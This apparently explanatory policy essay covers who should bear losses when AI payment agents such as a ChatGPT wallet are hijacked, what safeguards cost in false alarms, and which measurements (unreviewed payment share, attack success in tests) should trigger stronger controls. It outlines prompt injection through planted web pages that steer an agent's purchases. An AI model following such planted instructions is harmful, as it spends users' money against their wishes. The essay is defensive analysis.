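OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026 for a limited group of US subscribers, relies on users to check purchases. According to Chargeflow, the user approves each one with a biometric check such as Face ID, and must approve it again if a key detail changes. This should stop most purchases the user didn't want at all. But if a planted web page has led the assistant to recommend a bad product, the user's approval makes the purchase harder to dispute. OpenAI's terms leave refunds to others unless the law requires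 OpenAI to pay.

European victims may not be able to recover the money from developers either. A new EU directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, treats AI systems as products, making it easier to claim compensation for harm they cause. But Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that it excludes purely financial losses, such as money lost through a payment error. Britain has no liability rules specific to AI.

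### Who should pay?

Liability would do the most good if it fell mainly on the developer and the bank or card network. The developer controls the model and can monitor it for attacks, while the bank or card network can delay a suspicious payment or get the money back. Making users pay gives them a reason to check, but they can't make the model more robust, and many of their checks don't work. Merchants usually have even less control over whether somebody has hijacked a customer's agent.

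Britain already divides some fraud losses in a similar way. Since October 2024, its payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the recipient's bank has a reason to close accounts that criminals use. The rule is meant for deceived people, and how it applies when a criminal deceives an AI agent instead is less clear.

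A similar scheme for agents could divide most of the loss between the developer and the payment company. If a hijacked agent lost $1,000, the user might pay the first $50 and the two companies $475 each. Users who bear a small part of the loss keep some incentive to check.

Reimbursement also attracts false claims. Goodwin expects some customers who dislike what an agent bought to present their regret as a legitimate dispute. Customers could also blame a hijacking that never happened. Good records would help in judging these claims. Visa requires agents' instructions to have an expiry date and order confirmations to remain available for at least 120 days. If the record shows that a user asked for a flight under $400 and the agent bought a $900 gift card, the developer and the payment company should have to pay. But if the agent bought a suitable flight because a planted page praised the airline,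 the record would not reveal the attack.

Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers, and might refuse to let agents make payments in risky settings. Liability would also be hard to apply to open models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who builds an agent from such a model has no provider watching for attacks, and the model's developer may not know the agent exists.

### The case against spending more as reliance grows

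Safeguards also get in the way of honest users. FBT Gibbons describes how an AI agent can fail the extra security check that banks use for online card payments. The bank's software detects an internet address in a data centre and no typing or screen activity, so it requires proof that a person is present. The agent can't receive a code by text message or provide a fingerprint, so the purchase fails. Similarly, Goodwin says that asking users to approve the terms of every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

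False alarms can cost more than the attacks a filter stops. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, ten of which are attacks. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions will produce about 10,000 false alarms. If each takes a minute of staff time worth $1, the company pays about $1,100 for every attack it stops. That is worth paying to prevent a $20,000 theft but not a $200 one. With so many false alarms, staff would also start to dismiss warnings, including the nine correct ones.

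A company might benefit more from spending the money on reducing ordinary errors. Suppose these errors cost a firm $300,000 a year and attacks cost it $20,000. Spending $10,000 to cut errors by a tenth would save $30,000, while spending it to halve the attacks would save only $10,000. The evidence on criminals' efforts in 2026 suggests that many firms are in roughly this position. For some, the best extra security budget is zero. With α at 0.0001, even the first dollar is worth spending only if the expected loss is above $10,000.

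These are good reasons not to raise every safeguard automatically as people come to rely on a system, but weaker reasons to ignore growing reliance, because attackers respond to opportunities and honest mistakes don't. One way to allow for this uncertainty is to start with safeguards that help against both attacks and mistakes. Dickinson Bradshaw gives the example of an AI system that mistakenly orders 260 chicken nuggets. A spending cap would stop that order whether it came from a misunderstanding or a planted instruction, while a filter that looks only for planted instructions would miss the misunderstanding.

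### What should trigger more effort?

A firm could raise its safeguards when measurements show that it has become more exposed, instead of waiting for a loss. Useful measurements would include:

- the share of the agent's actions that take effect without review
- the share of planted attacks that reviewers and filters catch
- the most money the agent could lose before anyone could stop it
- the share of its payments that nobody can reverse
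- the attack success rate in tests that adapt to the firm's own defences

Payment volume and the share of payments that goes unreviewed are more useful in combination. Suppose an agent pays out $200,000 a month and 20% of that, or $40,000, goes unreviewed. A year later it pays out $600,000 a month and 60%, or $360,000, goes unreviewed. The unreviewed amount has grown ninefold, although payments have only tripled. To keep attacks from becoming more rewarding, the firm would have to cut the attack success rate to a ninth of its earlier level or bring the unreviewed amount back down, perhaps by holding payments to new recipients for review. It could decide in advance to repeat its attack tests each time the unreviewed amount doubles.

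A measure like this is easy to game if a quick click counts as a review. The firm can correct for that by planting test frauds. If staff approve every payment individually but catch only a tenth of the planted frauds, the firm should treat about 90% of the money as unreviewed.

Existing rules use triggers, but mostly for things other than reliance. Goodwin recommends asking for confirmation when an agent deals with an unusual merchant or amount. This can catch a suspicious payment, but it won't show that a firm has gradually stopped reviewing ordinary ones. Visa also monitors merchants. Since April 2026, its standard threshold in the United States and several other regions has been a fraud and dispute ratio of 1.5%, with at least 1,500 reports a month. This trigger is measurable and has consequences, but it counts losses that people have already reported, and it puts pressure on the merchant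 instead of the agent's developer.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes some account of reliance. Regulators consider a general-purpose model's reach, among other criteria, when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. They presume its reach is high once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But this threshold treats a model that drafts letters for 10,000 firms the same as one that pays their bills. AI developers' own safety frameworks have generally tied stricter safeguards to a model's capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. None of these rules depends on how much of an agent's work goes unreviewed.

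Payment networks are probably best placed to introduce such a trigger. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new US laws are unlikely soon and suggests private network rules that would also bind AI developers. A network already knows the value of each payment and can often tell whether an agent made it. If developers also had to report whether a person had confirmed each one, the network could require stronger safeguards from the developers whose agents moved the most money without confirmation.
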